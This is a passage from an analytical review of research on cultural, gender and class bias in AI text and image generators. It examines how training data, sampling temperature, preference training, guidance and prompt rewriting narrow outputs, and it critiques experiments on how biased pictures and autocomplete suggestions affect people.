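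The result shows that the data largely predict which categories lean male or female. The model could still exaggerate the bias a lot, so the figure doesn't mean that the data cause 64 percent of the bias and the model adds the rest. Suppose women are 40, 45 and 50 percent of the training pictures for three jobs, and 20, 35 and 50 percent of the generated ones. A straight line fits these figures perfectly, yet the model has tripled women's shortfall from 50 percent.

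The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few categories appeared with people who weren't white. No equivalent figure exists for nationality or class. But the training set contains stereotypes that a model could learn. When a caption included a word related to crime, the people in the picture were about three times as likely as usual to be labeled Middle Eastern.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, an open but now outdated language model whose training text is public. They had it complete sentences about food and clothing for 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They then searched the training text for documents that linked each food or garment to the culture.

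Generic items, such as chicken and jeans, made up 79 percent of the answers about food and 91 percent of those about clothing. Items the model had learned to associate with the culture in question made up only 4 percent of the food answers and 0.8 percent of the clothing answers. For food, the share of these associated items ranged from zero for Trinidad to 42 percent for Mexico. Almost all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the culture-specific ones. The model was also more likely to name another culture's food when a culture had little coverage.

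Li and colleagues consider the generic answers undesirable, but this is debatable. Many people in Japan wear jeans, and a model that described every Japanese neighbour in a kimono would miss the variety in how people there dress. Items borrowed from another culture are clearer mistakes, as when the model gave kimonos to South Koreans. Image models similarly put Korean people in clothes that aren't Korean.

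### How sampling sharpens a majority

If a model reproduced the proportions in its training data, minorities would still appear some of the time. One thing that can remove them is the sampling temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring them. A 60/40 split between two options becomes:

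0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

The split is now about 69/31. At a temperature of 0.25 it would be 84/16.

At a temperature of 1, the power is 1, so the probabilities don't change. The first stage of training, called pretraining, shouldn't sharpen them either. For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60 percent of brides in otherwise identical passages wear white and 40 percent wear red, a model that predicts 60/40 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that predicts 90/10 has an average penalty of 0.98.

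If a model sampled at a temperature of 1 depicts a group much more often than the relevant training text does, the excess must come from training. Either pretraining matched the text imperfectly or later training changed the proportions. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the excess to later training, when developers train the model to earn high rewards.

Many systems also use a cut-off called top-p, which drops the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, an option with a 4 percent chance can disappear, even at a temperature of 1.

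### How training on preferences sharpens a majority

After pretraining, developers usually collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

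A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two wedding stories, and 60 percent of annotators prefer the first. The usual method turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 10, the odds in favour of the first story rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model writes it 98 percent of the time. Sampling from a 60/40 split at a temperature of 0.1 would have the same effect.

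*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses this kind of analysis to show that such training vastly over-represents the majority's preference. This can happen even if the annotators don't dislike the other story, and the same process can eliminate one of two synonyms. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to narrow a model's output, and that careful tuning doesn't fully prevent it.

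Annotators' preferences may add to the problem. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers the model was already likely to give, even over equally correct alternatives. If so, an answer describing a typical wedding would earn a higher reward than an equally correct answer describing a less typical one.

### Where one family of models lost its variety

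In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, from each stage of training. They generated 16 outputs for every prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The figures in this table are percentages of the variety in the model that had only been pretrained.

| Version | Learning from example answers | Training on preferences | Rewards for checkable tasks | Variety left |
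|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Preference training isn't the only cause of the loss of variety, and for the Think version it was a minor one. That version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate example answers, which came from only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of examples and lost more of its variety in the preference stage. Six other versions went straight from pretraining to training on rewards and kept 93 percent of their variety on average.

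Fiction showed a large loss of variety. Sixteen stories from the pretrained model were equivalent to 6.9 different ones, while sixteen from the finished models were equivalent to about 2.6. The Think version's vocabulary became more varied over the same period, so its stories used different words to say similar things. Rettberg and Wigers noticed a similar pattern in their stories about small-town festivals. A language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 percent of the time, which helps explain why developers accept the loss of variety.

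These results probably overstate the effect of training somewhat. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which reduces a 40 percent option to 34 percent but a 10 percent option to 2.5 percent. Sampling at this temperature therefore removes more variety from a model that training has already narrowed. Some of the pretrained model's variety may also have been incoherence. The study doesn't record which characters or settings disappeared, so it can't show that cultural minorities were lost first.

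Dierking and colleagues studied culture more directly, through values. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one, and always rewarded the same side. Models trained by imitation soon chose that side for nearly all new dilemmas, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training.

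The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer it was. A similar loss could be one reason naming an identity in a prompt sometimes changes little in a story. But the researchers deliberately made the training one-sided and say it isn't meant to represent commercial models, which learn from many objectives at once.

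*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be less varied or more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further training can correct either mismatch.

### Guidance in image models

Many image models have a separate setting, called guidance, that trades variety for fidelity to the prompt. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction using the prompt and another without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

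guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

When *w* is 1, the result is the model's ordinary prediction given the prompt. Developers often set *w* much higher so that pictures match the prompt more closely and look cleaner.

Higher guidance favours pictures that are easy to recognise as examples of the prompt. It roughly multiplies the chance of each picture by the probability that someone could guess the prompt from it, raised to the power *w* − 1, where *w* is the guidance scale. In an invented example, half of a model's pictures for "a house in India" at *w* = 1 show a recognisably Indian house, from which someone could guess the prompt with a probability of 0.9. The other half show an apartment block, for which the probability is 0.6. Raising *w* to 7.5 makes the ratio of houses to apartment blocks 1.5⁶·⁵, or about 14 to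 1, so apartment blocks fall from half of the pictures to about 7 percent. A setting meant to improve accuracy can therefore make most of the pictures show the same type of home.

The results for Stable Diffusion 1.3 fit this account. Basu, Bahl and colleagues compared its pictures with real ones from the same country. Many of the generated pictures were realistic, but together they covered almost none of the variety in the real ones. Training and the very short prompts could also have reduced the variety. Running the same prompts at several guidance settings would show how much of the loss comes from guidance.

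### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues concluded from their Indian stories that even a slight majority in the training data can dominate a model's output almost completely. They argue that English-language sources such as Wikipedia contain plenty of material about Indian Muslims, so the near-absence of Muslims from the stories must come from the algorithm. They suspect that the model produces whatever is most likely instead of matching the mix in its data.

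Seth and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so the sampling can't have exaggerated a majority. If the model did exaggerate one, it learned to do so in training.

It isn't clear that GPT-4 Turbo exaggerated an imbalance in its training data. OpenAI hasn't published that data, so the researchers could compare the stories only with the population. They would need to compare them with English text about weddings in Uttar Pradesh, where Hindu weddings could be far more common than the state's population would suggest. None of the 100 baseline wedding stories for the state was Muslim, but that would happen about 13 percent of the time if the model gave Muslim weddings a probability of 2 percent (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If Muslim weddings were also 2 percent of the relevant text, the model would be matching it. The prompts asked for a ritual "from the state of" Uttar Pradesh, and text about a state's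 traditions may focus on its majority religion more than text about its residents does.

The caste results don't fit the winner-take-all claim well. That claim implies that a dominant group would be hard to displace, but asking for another story about a death was enough to end the General castes' dominance in Uttar Pradesh.

The evidence on training makes a weaker version of the claim plausible. Developers can turn modest majorities into near-total ones, so, as Seth and colleagues warn, more varied training data might not be enough. Running their prompts on each version of Olmo 3, whose training data is public, would test this properly.

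### The language of the prompt

When the prompt doesn't name a country, language strongly affects which groups are depicted. Le Jeune and colleagues found mostly South Asian characters in Hindi stories and mostly European ones in Ukrainian stories, as the differences between English and Spanish captions would suggest.

Once a prompt names the country, the language it is written in seems to matter much less, at least for prompt revision. Urman and colleagues wrote prompts about India in English and Hindi, and about Finland in Finnish and Swedish. DALL-E 3's rewriter added almost the same vocabulary whichever language the prompt used. For each country, nine of the ten most distinctive words were the same in both languages, including "kurta", "rickshaw" and "marigold" for India.

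One reason is that the image model may never receive the prompt in the user's language. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 53 percent of its revised prompts in other languages, so the language itself had more chance to affect its images.

### Measuring what prompt revision adds

That study used 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, counting every combination of language and place. Some of the revised prompts relied on tourist imagery. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in a nearby tree. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it described a runner by the Nile with the pyramids in the distance. When no place was named, it turned "a family" into a picnic with a checked blanket and lemonade, but gave each family member a different ethnicity. In some systems, the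 rewriter deliberately diversifies the people it describes.

Urman and colleagues measured how far each place was from the default with a markedness score:

markedness = 1 − cos(revised prompt with no place, revised prompt with the place)

Software first turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, if the text with no place is (1, 0) and the American one is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8 and the markedness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A Finnish text at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.4. The actual scores were 0.21 to 0.31 for the United States and up to 0.47 for Finland.

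The score includes differences unrelated to culture. A rewriter given the same prompt twice will usually produce two different texts, and the distance between them would count as markedness. The study doesn't measure this variation, which could account for some of the American score, perhaps most of it. The ranking of countries is more reliable, since the variation should affect all of them.

The flattening score, which averages two shares, can be written as:

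flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of a place's added words that are distinctive, meaning rare for other places. Spread is the share of the place's prompts that contain at least one of the top ten. If a rewriter adds 1,000 different words for a country and 200 are distinctive, prevalence is 0.20. If 238 of the country's 280 prompts contain one of the top ten, spread is 0.85 and the flattening score is 0.525.

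The high scores of the Swiss and Nordic places, up to 0.55 for Swedish prompts about Finland in GPT-Image-1.5, come entirely from spread. The cut-off for a distinctive word is set so that about a quarter of all words qualify, but only 15 to 22 percent of the words for the Swiss and Finnish places did. The design may even have lowered their prevalence, because Switzerland appears in the study three times, once for each language, and a word like "chalet" therefore counts as less distinctive than if Switzerland appeared once.

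The words that a rewriter adds to prompts could also explain particular errors. "Lederhosen" was one of the ten most distinctive words that Imagen 4's rewriter added for Switzerland when prompts were in French or Italian. A rewriter may also have added the lederhosen in the Gemini picture of a Swiss person.

### Giving the same image model both prompts

Urman and colleagues tested whether stereotypes in revised prompts affect the pictures or whether the image model would have drawn them anyway. They took English prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and gave both the originals and GPT-Image-1.5's revised versions to two open image models that do not rewrite prompts. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated flattening from those descriptions.

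| Place | SDXL Lightning: original prompt | SDXL Lightning: revised prompt | FLUX.2 [dev]: original prompt | FLUX.2 [dev]: revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Flattening rose in all eight comparisons. The image model was the same each time, so unless the difference was due to chance, the revised text must have caused it. This is much better evidence than the correlations between revised prompts and finished pictures.

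An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so the researchers evidently added prevalence and spread here instead of averaging them. On the scale used for the revised prompts, the rises would be from about 0.37 to 0.43 and from 0.42 to 0.49. The United Kingdom accounts for half of the total rise in SDXL Lightning and 80 percent of it in FLUX.2.

Individual words in the picture descriptions show what changed. With FLUX.2, descriptions of British pictures mentioned "union" and "jack", as in the flag, for about 12 percent of the original prompts and 40 percent of the revised ones, while "rain" rose from 0 to 9 percent. For Australian pictures, "desert" rose from 0 to 14 percent and "opus" from 2 to 11 percent, apparently because the software reduced "opera", from the Sydney Opera House, to its Latin singular. Some of the words that became more common, such as "sunset" in SDXL Lightning's pictures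 of Australia and the United States, suggest only that the rewriter tends to add attractive light.

India is a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts and so had learned these associations in training. Revising the prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and *rangoli* floor art. In SDXL Lightning's pictures of India, it also reduced "unpaved" from 7 percent to 0 and "doorway" from 20 percent to 6. Revision seems to have replaced some signs of a poor street with signs of a festival, changing the scene's class as well as its culture.

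### How far the result extends

For GPT-Image-1.5, the researchers could choose the language model that revises the prompts, and they tested only the small GPT-5.4 nano. A larger model might write fewer clichés, or it might just write them more skillfully. The researchers couldn't run the same controlled test on the rewriters in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4.

Prompt revision also explains only part of what the pictures show. In the three commercial systems, a vision-language model described the pictures of each place, and only 33 to 46 percent of the most distinctive words in those descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the place's revised prompts. The rest came from the image models or the vision-language model.

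The prompts with no place were all in English, so language could inflate the markedness scores for places outside the four English-speaking ones. With GPT-Image-1.5, machine translation of the non-English revisions back into English adds another difference.

Urman and colleagues tried to separate these effects for Switzerland. They generated pictures from prompts in German, French and Italian, from English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and from revised versions of the English prompts. Revising the prompts introduced words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", while changing the language mostly affected unrelated words such as "billboard" and "stovetop".

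This supports the view that revision adds stereotypes in other places too, but the distances reported for the Swiss test are harder to interpret. In SDXL Lightning, pictures from the revised prompts had a median distance of 0.78 from the default, but the study gives no matching figure for the unrevised English prompts. In the main experiment, unrevised prompts about India already had a median distance of 0.775 in that model, so 0.78 alone doesn't show that revision changed much.

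The paper's other results, like its flattening scores, complicate its conclusion about non-Western cultures. Places in the Middle East and North Africa have high markedness, but Finland's is higher. Revision had the largest effect on the United Kingdom, which is closer to the default than any country except the United States. Cameroon is the only sub-Saharan African country included. A simpler reading is that the rewriter adds a country's best-known tourist images to whatever the user asked for, and that the United States has fewer such images because its ordinary suburbs and offices are already the default.

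Even on that reading, the effects differ between countries. The Swiss evaluators in *Back to the Communities* didn't find their country's clichés demeaning, but an Egyptian who asks for a picture of a lawyer and gets a pharaonic backdrop may take it to imply that Egypt's interesting period ended long ago.

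## What the outputs do to the people who see them and write with them

Few experiments have tested how the outputs affect people. Audits examine only the outputs, so they can't show whether an image that puts pyramids behind a lawyer changes what viewers believe about Egypt. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* (2026), a review of research on gender bias, notes that researchers know much more about what models produce than about how it affects users. Most existing experiments concern gender or race. The main exception is a study of autocomplete that compared Indian and American writers.

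### Estimates made after seeing six pictures

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested whether generated faces affect people's ideas of how common something is. In four experiments, US residents looked at six pictures, answered questions about each and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a uniform set from Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, while others saw a varied set from versions the researchers had retrained.

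| What participants estimated | Uniform set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| Share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Share of Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying amounts of facial hair |
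| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, participants who saw a varied set gave lower estimates on all four questions, and those who saw a uniform set gave higher estimates on every question except the one about white people's share of jobs. Whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference. The paper's text reports which effects were statistically significant, but their sizes appear only in a chart.

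Participants gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, so it is hard to tell whether their beliefs had changed or they were just making a sensible guess. They had just described the facial hair of six Middle Eastern men when they were asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Without better information, many people would use those six men as a hint, and they might have forgotten the pictures by the evening.

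AlDahoul and colleagues call the lower estimates a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate can also be less accurate. Suppose 75 percent of the people in some job are white, and varied pictures reduce a viewer's estimate from 70 percent to 55. The estimate is now off by 20 percentage points instead of 5. Comparing viewers' estimates with employment statistics could have shown whether this happened for chefs or accountants.

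The questions about beards and head coverings are the most relevant to culture, because they test whether pictures with little variety make viewers think of a group as more uniform. The uniform sets also resembled real model output, since Stable Diffusion XL gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards.

### Associations and choices

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found much weaker effects when they measured associations instead of estimates. Across three studies, they told 1,881 people in the United States that the task was to try out a new image generator. Most participants saw four pictures from Stable Diffusion XL for each of 12 jobs, such as physicist and nurse, and the researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. A comparison group saw only objects such as books and phones. Participants then took an implicit association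 test, which uses how quickly people sort words to estimate how strongly they link men with brilliance.

In the first study, people who saw only male physicists and female nurses didn't link men with brilliance more strongly than the comparison group did. Their average was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.16.

Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened the link by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study and 0.13 in the second, but the link was 0.08 stronger in the third. Only the first result is statistically significant against this comparison group, and the average reduction of about 0.11 across the three studies is small enough to be due to chance. The pictures had no meaningful effect on participants' stated beliefs about gender.

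These results are compatible with those of AlDahoul and colleagues. People pick up the link between men and brilliance over a lifetime, so 48 more pictures that repeat it may add very little. Few people have a firm idea of how many tailors are men, so six pictures can easily change their estimate. If that is the explanation, pictures should influence viewers most on subjects they know little about. For most viewers that includes most of the world's cultures, so experiments on gender could underestimate the effect of cultural stereotypes.

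Sim and colleagues also found that the more often people used image generators, the more sexist the beliefs they expressed. The pictures may have caused this, or people with such beliefs may be more likely to use image generators.

Some experiments have measured judgements and choices. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research on image search in which people who saw stereotyped results favoured men more in hiring decisions. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues used character descriptions from GPT-3.5 in four experiments on first impressions, with 782 participants. They concluded that generative AI will amplify people's existing gender bias unless it has safeguards, and that safeguards can remove or even reverse that bias. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2025), Gao,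 Xia and Zhong found that people made fewer biased choices of content when fewer of the pictures were stereotyped, and that awareness of the problem wasn't enough by itself.

### How viewers judge biased pictures

Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, studied how people react to bias in pictures. They first generated portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs. Nearly all the portraits showed white men, who tended to be older. In an experiment, they then showed 495 participants pictures of either college students or older people, which they described as made by either AI or humans.

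Participants considered the pictures of students less biased when they believed that AI had made them. They did not consider the pictures of older people less biased when they attributed them to AI, but they did report more moral outrage at them. The paper's abstract doesn't report the size of these effects or the time between the pictures and the questions.

These are reactions to bias, so they don't show that anyone's view of students or older people changed afterwards. They are relevant to the fear that people will overlook AI's stereotypes because they trust machines to be neutral. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?* (2026), from the German research institute bidt, reports preliminary findings that people consider AI fairer than human creators. The result for students fits that fear, but the outrage over pictures of older people suggests that some viewers hold AI to a higher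 standard.

### One portrait for "a welfare recipient"

A single picture can't show that a model is biased, and many people find tables of percentages tedious. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) tried to solve both problems in *GLEaN* by blending many pictures into one. They had Stable Diffusion XL generate a large set of portraits for each of 40 prompts, including "a welfare recipient", "an elite" and "a janitor". Software discarded the faces turned too far to the side, lined up the eyes of the rest, and took the median colour at every point to produce one face per prompt.

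The blended faces of marginalised and criminal characters had darker skin than the others, and those of white-collar characters had lighter skin. This agrees with the audits that found a link between skin tone and job prestige.

The median gives a sharper face than an average would, but it hides minorities. If the brightness of one point is 40, 45, 50, 200 and 210 in five portraits, the average is 109 but the median is 50, because the two bright portraits barely affect it. A prompt that produced men 60 percent of the time could therefore give almost the same face as one that produced only men. Software classified six of the 40 blended faces as women, but women may have made up much more than 15 percent of the original pictures. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses this information.

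To test whether the faces inform people better than a table, the researchers showed one or the other to 291 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, gender, race and politics. Both groups noticed the bias in gender and skin tone. Immediately after seeing either format, participants trusted AI outputs less (by 0.59 standard deviations) and were less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally (by 0.62).

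People looked at the faces for an average of 56 seconds and the table for 83, but the two formats didn't differ significantly in what people understood or how concerned they were. Participants rated the table slightly higher for how well it communicated. With about 145 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't prove that the formats are equally good.

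Participants reported their attitudes toward AI, but not toward the people in the pictures. Ding and colleagues warn that the faces could reinforce stereotypes if people see them without an explanation. Asking participants what they thought of welfare recipients before and after seeing the faces would have tested this and provided some rare evidence on class.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

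Defaults can also affect what people write. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Of these participants, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which is now outdated. When they paused, it suggested up to ten words, which they could accept with one key.

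The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. The first public figures it suggested to Indians were almost all Western. Professional writers have complained about such defaults, but people may be less likely to notice them when they appear as a few grey words in the middle of a sentence.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
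| Average time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 53% | 42% |

The Indians saved 99 seconds per text and the Americans 71, a difference small enough to be chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because they divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions that person accepted, and Americans scored higher. But two people who both write 0.4 words per second would score 0.2 and 0.1 if one accepted two suggestions and the other four. The Indians accepted more suggestions, so they were likely to score lower however useful the suggestions were.

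The paper also reports that Indians edited suggestions in significantly more of their texts, 63.5 percent compared with 59.4 percent. But the test treated 100 random resamplings of the same texts as independent results, which makes almost any gap look significant. The resamplings vary so much that a four-point gap could easily be chance.

### Did the Indian texts become more American?

To compare style, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine between each pair of lists, much as Urman and colleagues did with revised prompts. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did.

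This shows that the two groups' writing became more alike, but not whose writing changed. To find out, the researchers compared each country's texts written with suggestions to the other country's unaided texts. Suggestions made Indian texts more similar to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts more similar to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the researchers didn't test whether the two differ. The significance test in the main comparison also treats almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote them.

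Vocabulary gives clearer evidence of which group moved toward the other. Indians writing without suggestions repeated words more often than Americans did. With suggestions, their vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', which hardly changed. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

The researchers also trained a simple program to tell Indian texts from American ones. It was right for 90.6 percent of the texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails, which mentioned no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9 percent without suggestions to 60 percent with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the emails written with suggestions.

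The emails are good evidence that suggestions change style as well as subject matter. But they don't show that the Indians came to write like Americans, because both groups may have come to write like GPT-4o. Its common suggestions for the email included "finds you well", a stock phrase in offices in many countries. A program trained to tell Indian from American writing, using only texts written without suggestions, could help to settle this. If it labelled Indian texts written with suggestions as American much more often than it labelled American ones as Indian, that would suggest the Indians had moved towards American writing.

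### What the Indian texts lost

Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian texts written with and without suggestions. One unaided text about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, describes worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, while one written with suggestions mentions new clothes, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An unaided text about biryani, a spiced rice dish, describes the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with suggestions praises the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

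The contrast is convincing in these examples, but the researchers didn't count such details, and they overstate the loss. They write that firecrackers and regional kinds of biryani were missing from the texts written with suggestions, but their own examples of those texts mention fireworks at Diwali and the biryani of Hyderabad. The comparison would be more reliable if readers counted the specific details in each text without knowing which texts were written with suggestions.

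There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians who saw suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 who saw none did, but chance alone would put all three in the larger group about 21 percent of the time. Christmas was about equally common in both groups. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 54 percent without suggestions and 44 percent with them, also a small difference in a sample of this size. None of the Indians wrote about the first public figure the model suggested. People apparently resisted suggestions about what to write about more than suggestions about how to describe it.

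### Testing culture and class directly

Researchers also fear larger effects that these experiments did not measure. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people who constantly receive Western suggestions could come to see their own culture as inferior, and that the resulting texts could be used to train future models. AlDahoul and colleagues worry that narrow depictions could lower the self-esteem of the people they depict. Both arguments draw on earlier research.

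A direct test for culture could use pictures of homes in Nigeria. One group would see a model's default pictures, another would see pictures that match the real mix of Nigerian housing, and a third would see unrelated pictures. The pictures would illustrate ordinary articles over several weeks, with no questions that reveal the study's purpose. A month later, in what looked like a separate survey, participants would estimate figures that official surveys record, such as the share of Nigerian households with electricity. Comparing their estimates with the real figures would show whether the pictures had made them better or worse informed. Participants could also choose between a Nigerian supplier and an equally good one from elsewhere. If some participants were Nigerian, the study could also test the fears about self-esteem.

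A similar experiment could test depictions of class, using the pictures that show "an unsuccessful person" in torn clothes. Researchers would later survey participants on how much they blame poverty on a lack of effort and whether they support spending on the poor.

Such studies would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and almost 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. AlDahoul and colleagues planned their sample around an effect of 0.5, which is optimistic for pictures that people saw weeks earlier.

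A writing experiment could add a group of Indians who get suggestions from a model trained on Indian writing. If their texts also became more alike and lost details, the problem would be partly autocomplete itself, not only its Western defaults. Participants could then write another text a week later without suggestions, to show whether the change in style lasted.

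## Attempts to correct the outputs, and the dispute over the target

Anyone who wants to correct a model's defaults has to decide what it should produce instead. The model could match the population, show groups equally often, show the full range of living conditions, follow the user's context or let the depicted community decide. The prompt "a family at home in India" shows how much these targets differ. Suppose a model makes 20 pictures for it:

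| Target | What the 20 pictures would show |
|---|---|
| Match the population | By the 2011 census, 16 Hindu families, 3 Muslim ones and 1 of another religion, with about 14 of the 20 homes in rural areas |
| Show groups equally | 3 or 4 families from each of the six religions that the census names |
| Show the full range of conditions | 4 homes at each of GeoDiv's five levels of affluence |
| Follow the user's context | Perhaps city flats for a user in Mumbai, and village houses for a charity writing about rural housing |
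| Let the community decide | Whatever a panel of Indians approves |

Equal shares for each religion would show Jains, who are about 0.4 percent of Indians, as often as Hindus. The result also depends on the choice of groups. Equal shares for the four legal caste categories would make a quarter of the families tribal, compared with about 9 percent of the population. Equal shares for each level of affluence would show a fifth of Indian families living in luxury. The targets are hard to combine, because six religions and five levels of affluence make 30 combinations, too many for 20 pictures.

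Matching the population avoids these distortions, but the pictures can still stereotype a group even when the totals are correct. If all three Muslim families were poor, the shares of religions and incomes could both still match the population. This target also helps little when a user makes only one picture, which would show a Hindu family about four times out of five.

Community members may reject images that match the statistics. Ugandan evaluators in *Back to the Communities*, for example, objected to pictures of rural poverty. A panel of urban Indians might likewise reject pictures of village homes, while villagers might object to being left out. Researchers can also limit a community's say. Bayramli and colleagues had raters mainly judge how closely pictures resembled photographs the researchers had downloaded through Bing.

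### What American users preferred

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, tested which target users favour. Their 719 participants, representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, first answered 15 statistical questions, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Six concerned the gender mix of CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (apparently teachers), thieves and terrorists, and the other nine disguised the study's purpose.

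Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one of the six groups. The number of women ranged from none to ten, and the participant chose the most appropriate mix.

Only 5 percent chose equal numbers of men and women when they believed the real numbers were unequal. Another 12 percent made the real majority the minority. Twenty-six percent chose exactly the share they had estimated, and about a third were off by one person in ten. They had answered many other questions between estimating and choosing, so some of those who were off by one may have been trying to match an estimate they had forgotten.

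Richter and colleagues conclude that users want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it. This describes the answers better than a preference for equal shares does, but it fits CEOs less well. Participants thought 80 percent of CEOs were men but chose pictures in which, on average, about 66 percent were men. Of these participants, 64 percent wanted fewer men than they believed there were, and 12 percent wanted more. The statistical questions may also have encouraged participants to choose pictures with accurate proportions.

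The experiment covered only gender, and the researchers call for tests of other attributes, such as ethnicity, and of contexts such as socioeconomic status. The result may not apply to culture. Most Americans have met nurses, but few have visited many homes in India, so their idea of a typical Indian home may come largely from pictures. Generated pictures can also shift such ideas, as AlDahoul and colleagues found with beards. A model that matched its pictures to people's ideas would then repeat the stereotypes that had shaped those ideas.

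Richter and colleagues mention this kind of feedback loop as a subject for future research, and they don't claim that users' preferences determine what is fair. Some participants seemed to want a typical example rather than an accurate mix. About 14 percent chose a picture showing only the majority gender, although they knew that the other gender was present in reality.

### Rewriting the prompt to avoid stereotypes

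The simplest corrections change only the prompt. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, then leading systems. It used 100 short prompts containing a nationality ("a photo of a Bangladeshi person"), a job or an adjective such as "beautiful" or "rude". Each system made four pictures per prompt.

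GPT-4o then answered 9 to 12 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the clothes reinforced a negative stereotype. The share of "yes" answers is the paper's Social Stereotype Index. GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, and the image models generated new pictures from them.

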